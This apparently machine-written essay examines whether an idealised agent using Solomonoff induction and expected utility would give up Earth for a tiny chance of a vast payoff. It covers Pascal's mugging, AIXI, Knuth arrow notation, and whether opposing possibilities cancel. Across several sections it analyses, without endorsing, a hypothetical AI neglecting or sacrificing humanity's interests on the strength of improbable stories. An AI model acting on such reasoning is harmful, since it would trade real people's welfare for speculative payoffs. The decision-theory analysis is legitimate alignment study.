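# Would an agent that reasons by Solomonoff induction give up Earth for a tiny chance of a vast payoff?

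## Solomonoff induction, expected utility and very large numbers

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It predicts what comes next in a record of observations by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the record, with more weight on shorter programs. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. An agent that adopted both theories would use Solomonoff induction to form its beliefs and expected utility theory to choose its actions.

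Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, described a case in which combining Solomonoff induction with expected utility seems to go badly wrong. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill a number of people too large for anyone to write out in ordinary digits. The story is almost certainly false, but Solomonoff induction still gives it some probability, and that probability multiplied by so many lives may outweigh everything on Earth. The name refers to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. Yudkowsky's quantities are all finite, so the case depends on how improbable Solomonoff induction makes the stranger's story and on how large a number a short description can specify.

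### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's theory works on strings of 0s and 1s, which can encode anything a computer stores, such as pictures or temperature readings. A hypothesis about a string is a program that prints it. For example, the string 01010101 could come from a program that prints 01 forever, or from one that prints 01 four times and then prints 1s forever. Both programs fit the string so far, but the first prints 0 next and the second prints 1. A theory of physics can also be written as a program, though a longer one, that contains the laws and a starting state, computes what follows, and prints what an observer would record.

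An explanation that is short in English may be long as a program. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares two explanations of lightning. Thor is quicker to name than Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulated Thor's complete mind would be far longer than one that computed the equations.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so one first has to fix a language, usually by choosing a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, given a description of it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the chosen universal machine print x. A string of a million zeros has a very small K because a short loop prints it. The record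 of a million fair coin flips almost always has a K close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

### The universal prior

The universal prior turns these lengths into probabilities. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Coin flipping explains the exponent. Someone who wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit would hit on one particular 10-bit program with probability 1/2^10, or one in 1,024. M(x) is the chance that a program written in this way prints something that starts with x. For the weights to behave as probabilities, no complete program may be the opening of a longer one. Programs such as 0, 10 and 110 can then coexist, with weights of 1/2, 1/4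 and 1/8, and however many others join them the total never passes 1.

The probability that the next digit is 0, given the record x, is M(x0)/M(x), the total weight of the programs that print x and then a 0 divided by the total weight of all the programs that print x. Suppose, for simplicity, that only three programs fit the record 01010101. The first has 10 bits and prints 01 forever. The second has 13 bits and switches to ones after the eighth digit. The third has 15 bits and switches to zeros at the same point. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 4 : 1, so the next digit is 0 with probability 33/37, about 89 per cent. If a 0 then appears, the second program is ruled out, and the first has 32/33 of the remaining weight.

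Hypotheses may also be probabilistic, like the claim that a coin is biased. For these, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, set out a second recipe, which lists every probabilistic hypothesis that a computer can at least approximate from below and gives each the weight 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of its place in the list. The two recipes yield slightly different numbers but are equivalent for the theory's purposes. Under the second, evidence multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened, so it seldom eliminates a hypothesis.

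*Pascal's Muggle* illustrates how evidence can offset a hypothesis's length. If one hypothesis needs 20 more bits than its rival, it starts out 2^20, or 1,048,576, times less probable. An observation that is 1,048,576 times more likely under the longer hypothesis makes the two equally probable. Evidence that strong is easy to get. Anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results becomes confident of an exact sequence that they would have given odds of about a million to one against a minute earlier. Each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's prior probability, and each bit of evidence in its favour doubles its odds. A complicated hypothesis can therefore quickly overtake a simpler one once observations favour it, but without such observations its full length penalty remains.

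### The choice of machine and the limits of computation

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the prior does too. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that every string's complexity K on U is within c bits of its K on V. Because U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V, and any program for V will run on U with that interpreter placed in front of it. If the interpreter is 2,000 bits long, no string is more than 2,000 bits more complex on U than on V. An interpreter for U that runs on V gives the bound in the other direction.

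How reassuring this is depends on whether the machines or the string are chosen first. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if two machines are fixed and the string then grows, the difference per digit shrinks towards zero. But the gap can be arbitrarily large if the machines are picked after the string, because one of them may have that string built in. Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, discusses the same trick with numbers, in which an objector invents a language where a one-bit program stands for any enormous number he likes. Tromp calls this cheating but concedes that nobody can formally define it. The consequence is more limited for an agent whose machine is already fixed. A constant of 2,000 bits corresponds to a factor of 2^2000 in probability, roughly a 1 followed by 602 zeros. That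 is enough to change a verdict about an ordinary claim, but it is tiny compared with the numbers that Yudkowsky's stranger can mention.

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. Sterkenburg gives a brief argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method could predict as widely as Solomonoff's does. For any computable predictor, an algorithm can build a string that the predictor never learns to predict. At each step, the algorithm calculates the probability that the predictor gives to each possible next digit, and adds a digit that received 50 per cent or less. Because an algorithm produces the string, the string is computable. So no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable string.

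A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one whose output matches x. It cannot determine how much weight remains to be added, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x. Forecasts are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such sums, and a later approximation to a ratio may be less accurate than an earlier one. An agent that reasons by Solomonoff induction is therefore an ideal that nobody could build. Yudkowsky's original question was about an AI that runs some bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction.

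Solomonoff induction gives a positive probability to every world that a computer could simulate, because every program has a finite length and therefore a weight above zero. This is the property that matters most for the mugging. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the idea to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the data. The idea also has a practical justification. Evidence multiplies a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever evidence arrives, and Solomonoff induction guarantees accurate prediction in the long run only if the agent has never ruled out the truth. But this means the agent may not rule out absurdities either. If a program can describe a world in which the stranger has his magic powers, the agent must give that world some weight.

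### Expected utility

An action's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' values to the agent, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given the action. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10 and a 50 per cent chance of $100. If value equals the dollar amount, the first option has an expected utility of 10 and the second has 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent gambles.

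In Rathmanner and Hutter's other example, a test shows a 10 per cent chance that a patient has cancer. Failing to act on a real cancer has a loss of 1, and treating or further testing a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for acting as though the patient has cancer and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for doing nothing. (Rathmanner and Hutter print 0.01 for the second figure, an arithmetical slip that doesn't change which option is better.) Acting is better even though the patient probably doesn't have cancer, because missing a cancer is so much worse than treating a healthy patient. Few people would find this strange at 10 per cent, and the formula has no threshold below which a probability stops counting.

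Rathmanner and Hutter justify maximising expected reward on the grounds that, given arbitrarily many tries, the action with the highest expected reward does best. This is a good reason for a poker player to follow the rule, but a weaker one for an agent facing a single gamble that would almost certainly never succeed even if the agent could repeat it every second for the life of the universe.

### AIXI

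Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, combined the two theories in an idealised agent called AIXI. According to the abstract of his 2000 paper, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), decision theory solves the problem of rational action if the agent knows the true probabilities, and Solomonoff's theory supplies probabilities when the agent doesn't know them.

At each step, AIXI chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, which Leike and Hutter keep between 0 and 1. The hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the programs whose output matches the history so far and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. For each possible course of action, it calculates the total future reward under each program, discounting distant rewards, and takes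 the weighted average of these totals. It then takes the first step of the course with the highest average.

Suppose that two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so that their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, pressing the left button earns 0.1 and pressing the right button earns nothing. Under the longer program, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 1. The expected reward is about 0.089 for the left button and 0.111 for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though the program under which that button earns nothing is eight times as probable as the other.

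The choice of universal machine also matters more when acting on the universal prior than when predicting with it. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. They construct a universal machine whose prior assigns a high probability that any departure from a chosen routine leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows the routine as long as the routine's expected rewards stay above some positive threshold. A predictor with a bad prior can correct itself because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but an agent that never tries an action may never get evidence that the action was safe.

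### Naming very large numbers

The numbers in Yudkowsky's case require a special notation introduced by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow stands for exponentiation, which is repeated multiplication. Two arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, three for repeating the two-arrow operation, and so on.

| Expression | How it unfolds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3↑(3↑3), or 3^27 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
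| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑(3↑↑3) | a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3) | see below |

The number in the third row is already far larger than any physical quantity. A tower of four threes, 3↑↑4, has about 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80, has 81. The tower for 3↑↑↑3 has more than seven trillion further levels. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 is the last member of a series in which each number gives the height of the next tower of threes: 3, then 3↑↑3, then 3↑↑↑3, then a tower of 3↑↑↑3 threes, and so on. The series has 3↑↑↑3 members.

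A short program can specify this number because it needs only the rule for the arrows, not the digits. One arrow means exponentiation. With more arrows, 3↑…↑1 is 3, and 3↑…↑b means applying the operation with one arrow fewer to 3 and the result for b − 1. This rule takes a few lines in any programming language, and going from four arrows to five changes a single character. The time and memory the program would need to finish grow out of all proportion to its length, but Yudkowsky stressed that Solomonoff induction doesn't assign a program a lower probability for needing more of either.

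Tromp presents a 49-bit program, written in a minimal language called binary lambda calculus, whose output exceeds Graham's number. Graham's number is the last in a sequence of 64 numbers. The first is 3↑↑↑↑3, and each later one is two 3s with as many arrows between them as the previous number. Solomonoff induction gives a 49-bit program a weight of 2^−49, about one in 563 trillion. By the invariance theorem, moving to another language adds at most a fixed number of bits.

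The longest time a Turing machine can run before halting also grows extremely fast as states are added. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that a machine with five internal states and two symbols halts within 47,176,870 steps if it starts on a blank tape and halts at all. One known machine with six states halts only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, and it fits into 60 bits in Tromp's encoding. No computable formula can keep up with this growth. If one did, a computer could determine whether any given machine halts by running it for the number of steps the formula gave, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

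Most large numbers with n binary digits need a program about n bits long, because there are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than that. Numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3 are exceptions, since a short rule can generate them. A hypothesis about 3↑↑↑↑3 people needs a longer program than the number alone, because it must also specify a world that could contain them, which may take thousands of bits or many more. But most of those bits describe the rules of the world, and the program barely gets longer when the stranger adds another arrow.

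## The argument that a vast payoff would outweigh Earth

The stranger in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* threatens to run a Turing machine that simulates 3↑↑↑↑3 people and kills them, unless he gets five dollars. For the threat to be real, the everyday world would have to be a computer simulation inside a larger world that can run simulations of any finite size, and the stranger would need a continuing link to an operator in that larger world. A program that describes all of this is much longer than the phrase "magic powers" suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that the extra length makes the story exponentially less probable than it sounds, but replied that the number of victims is large enough to outweigh this. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has characters, and then a 1 leaves it practically unchanged.

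The Bible has roughly three million letters, and dividing a number by a 1 followed by that many zeros removes about three million digits. Even 3↑↑4, which has 3.6 trillion digits, would lose fewer than one in every million.

Most people who heard the threat would laugh and assume the stranger was a philosopher trying to make quick money, but Yudkowsky worried about how a machine would respond. A computer checks whether an answer is reasonable only if its code includes that check. If a philosopher made the threat as a joke to a machine without that check, the tiny chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths might override everything else in its calculations. Yudkowsky asked how much "the mere Earth" would matter by comparison.

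A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that nobody has such powers and that no machine can simulate even one person. An agent with the universal prior would consider this almost certainly right, but it couldn't give the story zero probability.

### Paying, neglecting Earth and giving it up

The story can support three different conclusions, and they don't all need the same assumptions.

One possibility is that the agent pays the five dollars, which it does if paying lowers the expected number of deaths by enough to be worth five dollars. The harm is small, and a designer concerned only with this loss could prevent it by giving the agent no money.

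The agent could also neglect ordinary affairs, even if no stranger approaches it. Some programs describe worlds in which the agent's slightest action affects an enormous number of people. If those programs dominate the calculation, hunger and war on Earth barely affect the result. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regretted not making clear in his original post that the problem is general and the mugger only illustrates it. The agent might still look after Earth if it calculated that Earth's survival made a vast payoff most likely, but it would be protecting Earth only as a means to that payoff and would stop if the calculation changed.

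The remaining conclusion, that the agent gives up Earth, requires some action that sacrifices Earth and does more to secure the vast payoff than any alternative. Yudkowsky's post contains no such trade because the stranger wants only five dollars, but he could easily be made to demand that the agent let everyone on Earth die. The agent would then have to consider that Earth's people might someday save a vast number of others by an equally improbable route, and that letting them die would prevent this. Arithmetic can determine how large a payoff must be before Earth stops mattering for its own sake, but the agent's choice then depends on small differences between very improbable stories.

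### The premises

Yudkowsky didn't number his premises, but the argument needs five:

1. The prior penalises a hypothesis only for the length of its description.
2. The payoff in a hypothesis can grow faster than this penalty as the description gets longer.
3. Utility rises with the number of lives, without any limit.
4. The agent maximises expected utility.
5. Opposing possibilities, such as the chance that paying the stranger causes the deaths, do not cancel exactly.

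A formula brings them together. Let N be the number of people under threat, p the probability that they die if the agent refuses, q the probability that they die if it pays, and c the value of what it hands over. Paying is better than refusing when

N × (p − q) > c.

Premises 1 and 2 allow N to grow while p shrinks much more slowly. Under premise 3, doubling the number of lives can double their value, however many there are already, and under premise 4 the agent decides only by the product. Premise 5 rules out a p − q of exactly zero, which would make the size of N irrelevant. The difference must also be positive, since a negative one would be an equally overwhelming reason to refuse.

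The first two premises are mathematical facts about Solomonoff induction, so someone who dislikes them has to choose another prior. Premise 3 describes what the agent values. It assumes that simulated people count as much as anyone else, although the argument wouldn't need that assumption if the stranger instead threatened flesh-and-blood people in another universe. AIXI doesn't satisfy this premise because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and it discounts distant ones, so the argument concerns an agent that forms beliefs as AIXI does but has a different scale of value. Premise 4 is a rule for making choices, and premise 5 is a claim about how the probabilities turn out.

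Even together, the five premises don't imply that the agent is making a mistake. That is a separate judgement, which Yudkowsky made when he wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, though he couldn't say what standard he was holding the agent's answer to. Anyone who shares his judgement has to give up at least one premise, while someone who accepts all five without sharing it has learned something surprising about what to do.

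### How many lives outweigh Earth

The probability of the stranger's story depends on how many more bits it needs than the ordinary account of the world. Both must reproduce everything the agent has observed, so the bits they share, such as those for the laws of physics, don't affect the comparison. A program for the stranger's story might contain the whole ordinary program and add the outer world, his link to it, his intention to carry out the threat, and the number of victims. If the additions take k bits and both accounts fit the evidence equally well, his story is 2^k times less probable than the ordinary one.

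Suppose the stranger threatens to kill a googol people, or 10^100. Since 2^332 is about 10^100, 332 extra bits reduce the expected number of deaths to about one. Yudkowsky used this calculation in *Pascal's Muggle* to dismiss a stranger's offer to save a googol lives. Specifying the laws of a higher universe and the state of mind of someone living in it would surely take more than 332 bits, which is only enough for about 41 characters of ordinary text.

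Earth has about 8 billion people, or roughly 2^33, so a googol deaths outweigh Earth only if the story takes fewer than about 299 bits to specify. The limit is higher if the agent would give up only five dollars. If it could otherwise save one life for every $5,000, five dollars are worth a thousandth of a life, and the limit rises to about 342 bits. The table gives these limits for several payoffs.

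| Lives at stake | Outweigh five dollars if the story costs fewer than | Outweigh Earth if the story costs fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (a quintillion) | 70 bits | 27 bits |
| 10^80 | 276 bits | 233 bits |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 342 bits | 299 bits |
| 10^(10^6) | 3,321,938 bits | 3,321,895 bits |

The two limits are 43 bits apart in every row because, on these assumptions, Earth is worth about 2^43 times as much as five dollars. For a payoff of a quintillion lives, 43 bits is more than half of the five-dollar limit. For 10^(10^6) lives, it is about one part in 77,000, so almost any story probable enough to make the agent give up five dollars is also probable enough to make it give up Earth.

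Nobody knows how many bits the stranger's story needs. A million seems generous, since that is 125,000 characters, or a short book. The probability is then 2^(−1,000,000), or about 10^(−301,030). For the expected deaths to equal Earth's 8 billion lives, the stranger has to threaten about 10^301,040 people. If the stranger instead threatens 10^(10^6) people, a 1 followed by a million zeros, the expected number of deaths is about 10^698,970. That 10^(10^6) takes very few bits to name, and Tromp's 49-bit program produces a far larger number, one that exceeds Graham's number.

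These results hardly depend on the estimates that went into them. Earth may be worth more than the people now alive, because they may have descendants. *Pascal’s Muggle* very loosely estimates the future that could follow from present-day Earth at 10^80 centuries of life. If the agent counts each of those centuries as a life, the break-even figure rises from 10^301,040 to 10^301,110, still far below 10^(10^6). The story might also take a billion bits instead of a million. Its probability would then be about 10^(−301,029,996), but the stranger could offset this by raising 10^(10^6) to 10^(10^9).

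Having value grow more slowly with the number of lives saved doesn't protect Earth either, unless the growth eventually stops. Suppose the agent scores an outcome by roughly the number of digits in the number of lives saved, so that saving 8 billion people scores about 10 and saving a googol scores about 100. With a million-bit story, the stranger now has to name a number with around 10^301,031 digits to outweigh Earth. The tower of five threes has more digits than that.

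One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a quick way to see how certain the agent would need to be that the stranger is lying. Suppose the stranger threatens N deaths, and the agent thinks the chance that the threat is real is only one in the square root of N. For the numbers in question, no human being has ever had grounds for that much confidence. The expected number of deaths is still N divided by the square root of N, which is the square root of N.

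### Why one exponentiation is too little

The stranger cannot raise the expected payoff by spelling out a larger number digit by digit. Each decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits, so an extra digit makes the number ten times larger and the hypothesis ten times less probable, and the product of the two stays the same. An exponent takes fewer bits, because a program can specify 10^100 with only the numbers 10 and 100 and the operation that combines them. But a payoff of 10^m lives can offset at most about 3.3 × m bits of description. For exponents like 18, 80 or 100, that is far fewer bits than the program needs to describe the stranger's world.

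A second exponentiation makes the exponent itself enormous and adds only a few bits to the story. Yudkowsky's example in 2013 was a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. A story that promised a googolplex lives would have to be more than 3 × 10^100 bits long for the penalty to reduce the payoff to one expected life. That is over 10^20 bits for every atom in the observable universe, far more than anyone could claim a story about a magician in an alley needs. He concluded that a payoff must involve at least two exponentiations to outgrow a penalty that involves one. The four arrows in the original post went far beyond what the argument required, and he later thought they had put readers off. He had seen people online approximate such numbers as "a billion".

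### The difference from Pascal's wager

Hájek and Jackson set out Pascal's wager as a decision table in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Someone who wagers for God, whether by believing or by living as a believer, receives infinite utility if God exists. Every other outcome has some finite value. If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ plus a finite amount. This is infinite for any p above zero, even one in a trillion, whereas the expected utility of not wagering for God is finite.

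The wager gets its force from an infinite payoff, which also opens it to objections that don't apply to the mugging. Classical versions of expected utility theory don't allow infinite utilities, because of an axiom called continuity. If someone ranks C above B and B above A, the axiom requires some gamble between C and A to be exactly as good for that person as B. A person who values heaven infinitely violates this axiom, because they prefer any chance of heaven, however small, to a certain dollar, so no gamble between heaven and nothing is worth exactly a dollar to them. The stranger's payoffs are finite and consistent with the axiom. For an agent that simply counts lives, a chance of about 10^(−999,990) of saving 10^(10^6) people is exactly as good as saving Earth, and any smaller chance is worse.

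Hájek and Jackson also discuss people who leave the decision to luck, such as someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The same is true of a plan to wager only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Pascal's premises therefore don't show that anyone is required to wager outright. An agent that used the same lottery to decide whether to pay the stranger would get only a millionth of the expected benefit, so it must pay outright to maximise expected utility.

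The most familiar reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. Yudkowsky thought this dealt with the original wager easily, since for every god who rewards believers one can imagine another who doesn't, such as a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* adds that the rival rewards need not come from gods, and could come from a machine that produces supreme pleasure. It is easy to say that these rewards balance because they are all infinite, but finite quantities balance only if they are exactly equal. In the million-bit story with 10^(10^6) victims, if the chance that refusing kills them exceeds the chance that paying kills them by just one part in a trillion of the story's probability, the difference still amounts to 10^698,958 expected lives.

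Pascal's argument didn't need an infinite reward either. Hájek and Jackson point out that his audience is finite, so among the readers who give God any probability above zero, there is a smallest such probability. A finite reward large enough to persuade that reader would persuade the others too. This closely resembles the mugging, but it assumes the readers' probabilities are fixed before anyone chooses the reward. The stranger can't assume this about a Solomonoff agent, because a larger promise may need a longer description and so be less probable. His argument therefore depends on premise 2, that the promised payoff grows faster than its probability shrinks.

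### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the problem into the academic literature in 2009 with a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, also called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and proposes a deal: if Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring back double its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger then offers two thousand times the contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal reasonably answers that a stranger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

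The mugger then offers happy days of life instead of money. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and measures it in such days, with 2,000 counting exactly twice as much as 1,000. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers at one in a quadrillion (10^15), and the chance that he has them and will also keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18). The expected gain is 10^18 ÷ 10^16 = 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the wallet. Pascal says he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are finite, and Pascal pays.

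At those odds, Pascal would give up Earth for a promise of a little over 10^30 happy days, if he counted everybody's happy days like his own and each of the 8 billion people now alive had forty happy years left. Earth would then be worth about 10^14 happy days.

Bostrom's dialogue never mentions Solomonoff induction. Pascal commits himself to a probability for "any promise" before he hears what the promise is, so his probability can't fall as the offer rises, and a large enough multiple of 10 quadrillion is bound to win. He had resisted the earlier offer of 20,000 livres by letting the probability fall. A Solomonoff agent would turn down Bostrom's mugger, because sixty bits of description are enough to offset a payoff of a quintillion, and a working description of the Seventh Dimension would take far more. Yudkowsky made much the same criticism in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he wrote that he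 would happily give odds of less than one in 10^18 that a random person runs the world as a simulation. The mugger could have overcome this objection just as easily by promising a googolplex of days. But because Bostrom chose a smaller figure, his dialogue doesn't show what interested Yudkowsky, which is that the agent's probabilities do fall as the promises grow, only far too slowly.

### How the name spread

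By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted coining the term "Pascal's mugging". He complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that people had begun to use it for the feeling of being mugged by any charitable appeal with very high stakes, whether or not the chance of success was small. In his view, the problem with Pascal's wager is the low probability, and high stakes don't make a probability low. He also didn't want the term applied to ordinary physics. About 10^80 atoms lie within range of telescopes, and he held that hypotheses about a universe of that size, taken at face value, shouldn't cause this kind of problem.

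Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) is an example of the wider use, though not quite the one that annoyed Yudkowsky. Its mugger sits in a pub and wants a pint of beer. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's fate. The probability really is tiny, as in the original case, but the argument involves no magic powers or numbers so large that they need up-arrow notation.

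Cases like Balfour's make it harder to confine the problem to numbers like a googolplex. Yudkowsky was right that a story about magic powers takes too many bits to specify for 10^80 lives to make up for it. A hypothesis about the ordinary future doesn't need those extra bits, because it relies on galaxies and physics that the agent already believes in. Suppose that some action would sacrifice Earth's 8 billion people for a one in 10^60 chance of securing 10^80 lives that would otherwise never exist. The expected gain is 10^20 lives, so an agent that counted all lives equally would accept. Yudkowsky didn't worry about such offers because he didn't expect them to be the best ones available. He thought that people who live before anyone has settled the fate of the galaxies should find plenty of ways to influence it at reasonable odds. If that prediction about the agent's choices turned out to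 be wrong, expected utility theory would still favour giving up Earth.

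## Whether opposite possibilities cancel out

Paying the stranger makes sense only if it lowers the chance that his victims die. They die with probability p if the agent refuses and with probability q if it pays. If p equals q, the number of victims doesn't affect whether the agent should pay.

Several commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007 thought the two probabilities were equal. Andrew pointed out that the stranger might kill everyone after taking the five dollars, or spare everyone after a refusal. Tom McCabe compared the threat to typing the letters QWERTYUIOP. The world might be a simulation whose operators respond to those letters by causing almost endless suffering, but McCabe saw no reason to avoid typing them, because typing them could just as easily save lives.

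Nick Tarleton replied that a threat is surely at least weak evidence of what the stranger will do. People who make threats carry them out more often after a refusal than after a payment. Another commenter doubted that this applies to a being from outside the Matrix, whose motives may be nothing like a person's. But even an extremely weak link between refusal and killing can matter. Suppose that, if the stranger has his powers, the chance that he kills his victims is 50 per cent when the agent pays and 50.00001 per cent when it refuses. In the million-bit story with 10^(10^6) victims, refusing then adds about 10^698,963 expected deaths.

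Yudkowsky's own reply didn't depend on the stranger's psychology. An agent that uses Solomonoff induction calculates the probabilities of the two opposite possibilities and doesn't adjust them to match. He wrote that even if they differ by only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, multiplying that difference by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives practically 3↑↑↑↑3. He was right about the arithmetic, because 2 to the power of a googolplex is smaller than an exponential tower of six threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is a far taller tower.

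One commenter defended McCabe by saying that, as far as anyone knows, typing QWERTYUIOP is exactly as likely to save the universe as to destroy it. This may be a sensible attitude for a person who can't calculate either probability. But not knowing which probability is larger is different from knowing that they are equal, and an ideal Solomonoff agent knows both probabilities. A computer that approximated them by running programs for a limited time would also get two totals, which would rarely be exactly equal. It would act on the larger one, and its choice might change after it ran the programs for longer.

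To protect Earth, p and q would have to be almost equal. In the million-bit story, each is around 2^(−1,000,000). For 10^(10^6) lives to matter less than Earth's 8 billion, p and q must differ by less than about 2^(−3,321,895). Written in binary, they would have to agree for more than two million digits after the zeros they both start with. The lengths of the programs don't guarantee that two unequal totals differ by more than this, so premise 5 isn't a theorem. But unless some symmetry forces the totals to agree, such a close match would be an extraordinary coincidence.

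Leike and Hutter showed that such a symmetry can exist by constructing a universal machine on which every choice is equally good for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. If each action is a 0 or a 1, every program on this machine starts with m extra bits, one for each step. Each bit determines whether the rest of the program receives the agent's actual action (0) or the opposite action (1) at that step. So for every program in which refusing kills the victims, there is another of the same length in which paying kills them, and the two cancel.

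This would protect the agent from the stranger, but it would also make all its other choices pointless. It would see no difference between putting out a fire on Earth and starting one. It couldn't learn the difference from experience either, because a separate bit determines whether the program reverses each action. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machine is unnatural, since its shortest program has more than m bits. They also acknowledge that the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

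### Whether larger threats are less credible

Andrew also argued that anyone who can imagine a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 should be able to imagine a probability as small as 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky answered that the agent has to calculate the probability from program lengths rather than choose it to suit the number, and that the result is far larger than 1/3↑↑↑↑3.

A better reason to distrust large threats is that liars can make them without effort. One commenter noted that even someone who could kill a vast number of people would gain by exaggerating and asking for more money. Once a number is too large to check or imagine, he argued, the listener learns nothing from its exact size.

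To keep the expected number of deaths from growing with the size of the threat, credibility has to fall at least in proportion to the number of victims. Suppose that a threat to kill one person has a one in a million chance of being real, and that this chance halves every time the number of victims grows tenfold. A threat against a googol people would still have about 10^64 expected deaths. If the chance instead falls tenfold each time, the expected number of deaths stays at one in a million however many victims the stranger names. For 3↑↑↑↑3 victims, a number that can be written as a tower of threes, the penalty in bits would also be a tower of threes, only about one level shorter.

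Experience with ordinary threats might support a rule like this for numbers up to thousands or millions. But the rule can't hold indefinitely under the universal prior, because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes so few bits to describe. Once the stranger has said the number, a program in which his threat is real may need almost no extra bits for it. Even a program in which the threat is empty must reproduce the agent's record of the conversation, including the number. The program in which the threat is real can reuse that number by specifying that the stranger kills as many people as he said, however many arrows he used.

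The dishonesty of other muggers makes little difference here. Suppose the agent's ordinary account implies that a lying mugger will certainly say 3↑↑↑↑3. Hearing those words then leaves the ordinary account's weight unchanged, and no observation could increase it. A program in which the stranger has his powers and says the same words also keeps its full weight. If that program is k bits longer, its odds against the ordinary account are still 1 to 2^k, even if everyone who made such a threat before was lying.

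*A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010) suggests a different way for the penalty to grow. It discusses Tarleton's version of the mugging, in which the stranger threatens to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of whatever the agent considers bad. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description, but a world that is actually that bad by the agent's standards might take far more bits to describe.

Wei Dai objected that a short program could find such a world. It would go through all possible worlds one by one, ask a simulation of the agent's brain how bad each one is, and stop when the answer was 3↑↑↑↑3 units. If the agent's values allow such an answer, the program needs little more than descriptions of the brain and the number. Even if describing the brain took a quintillion bits, a tower of five threes would more than make up for the penalty on the program's length. Dai later conceded that his argument fails if no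 computer can calculate how bad the agent considers a world. That would be true of an agent whose values depended on Kolmogorov complexity, but not of one that simply counts deaths.

A penalty in proportion to the number of victims therefore needs some basis other than program length. In a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested basing it on how few people could have sole control over the fates of so many others.

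### Why observations don't settle the matter

A lifetime of uneventful observations does not rule out the stranger's story, even if nothing the agent sees suggests that the world has an outside operator. Solomonoff induction discards only programs that make wrong predictions, and a program can contain an outside operator without predicting anything unusual.

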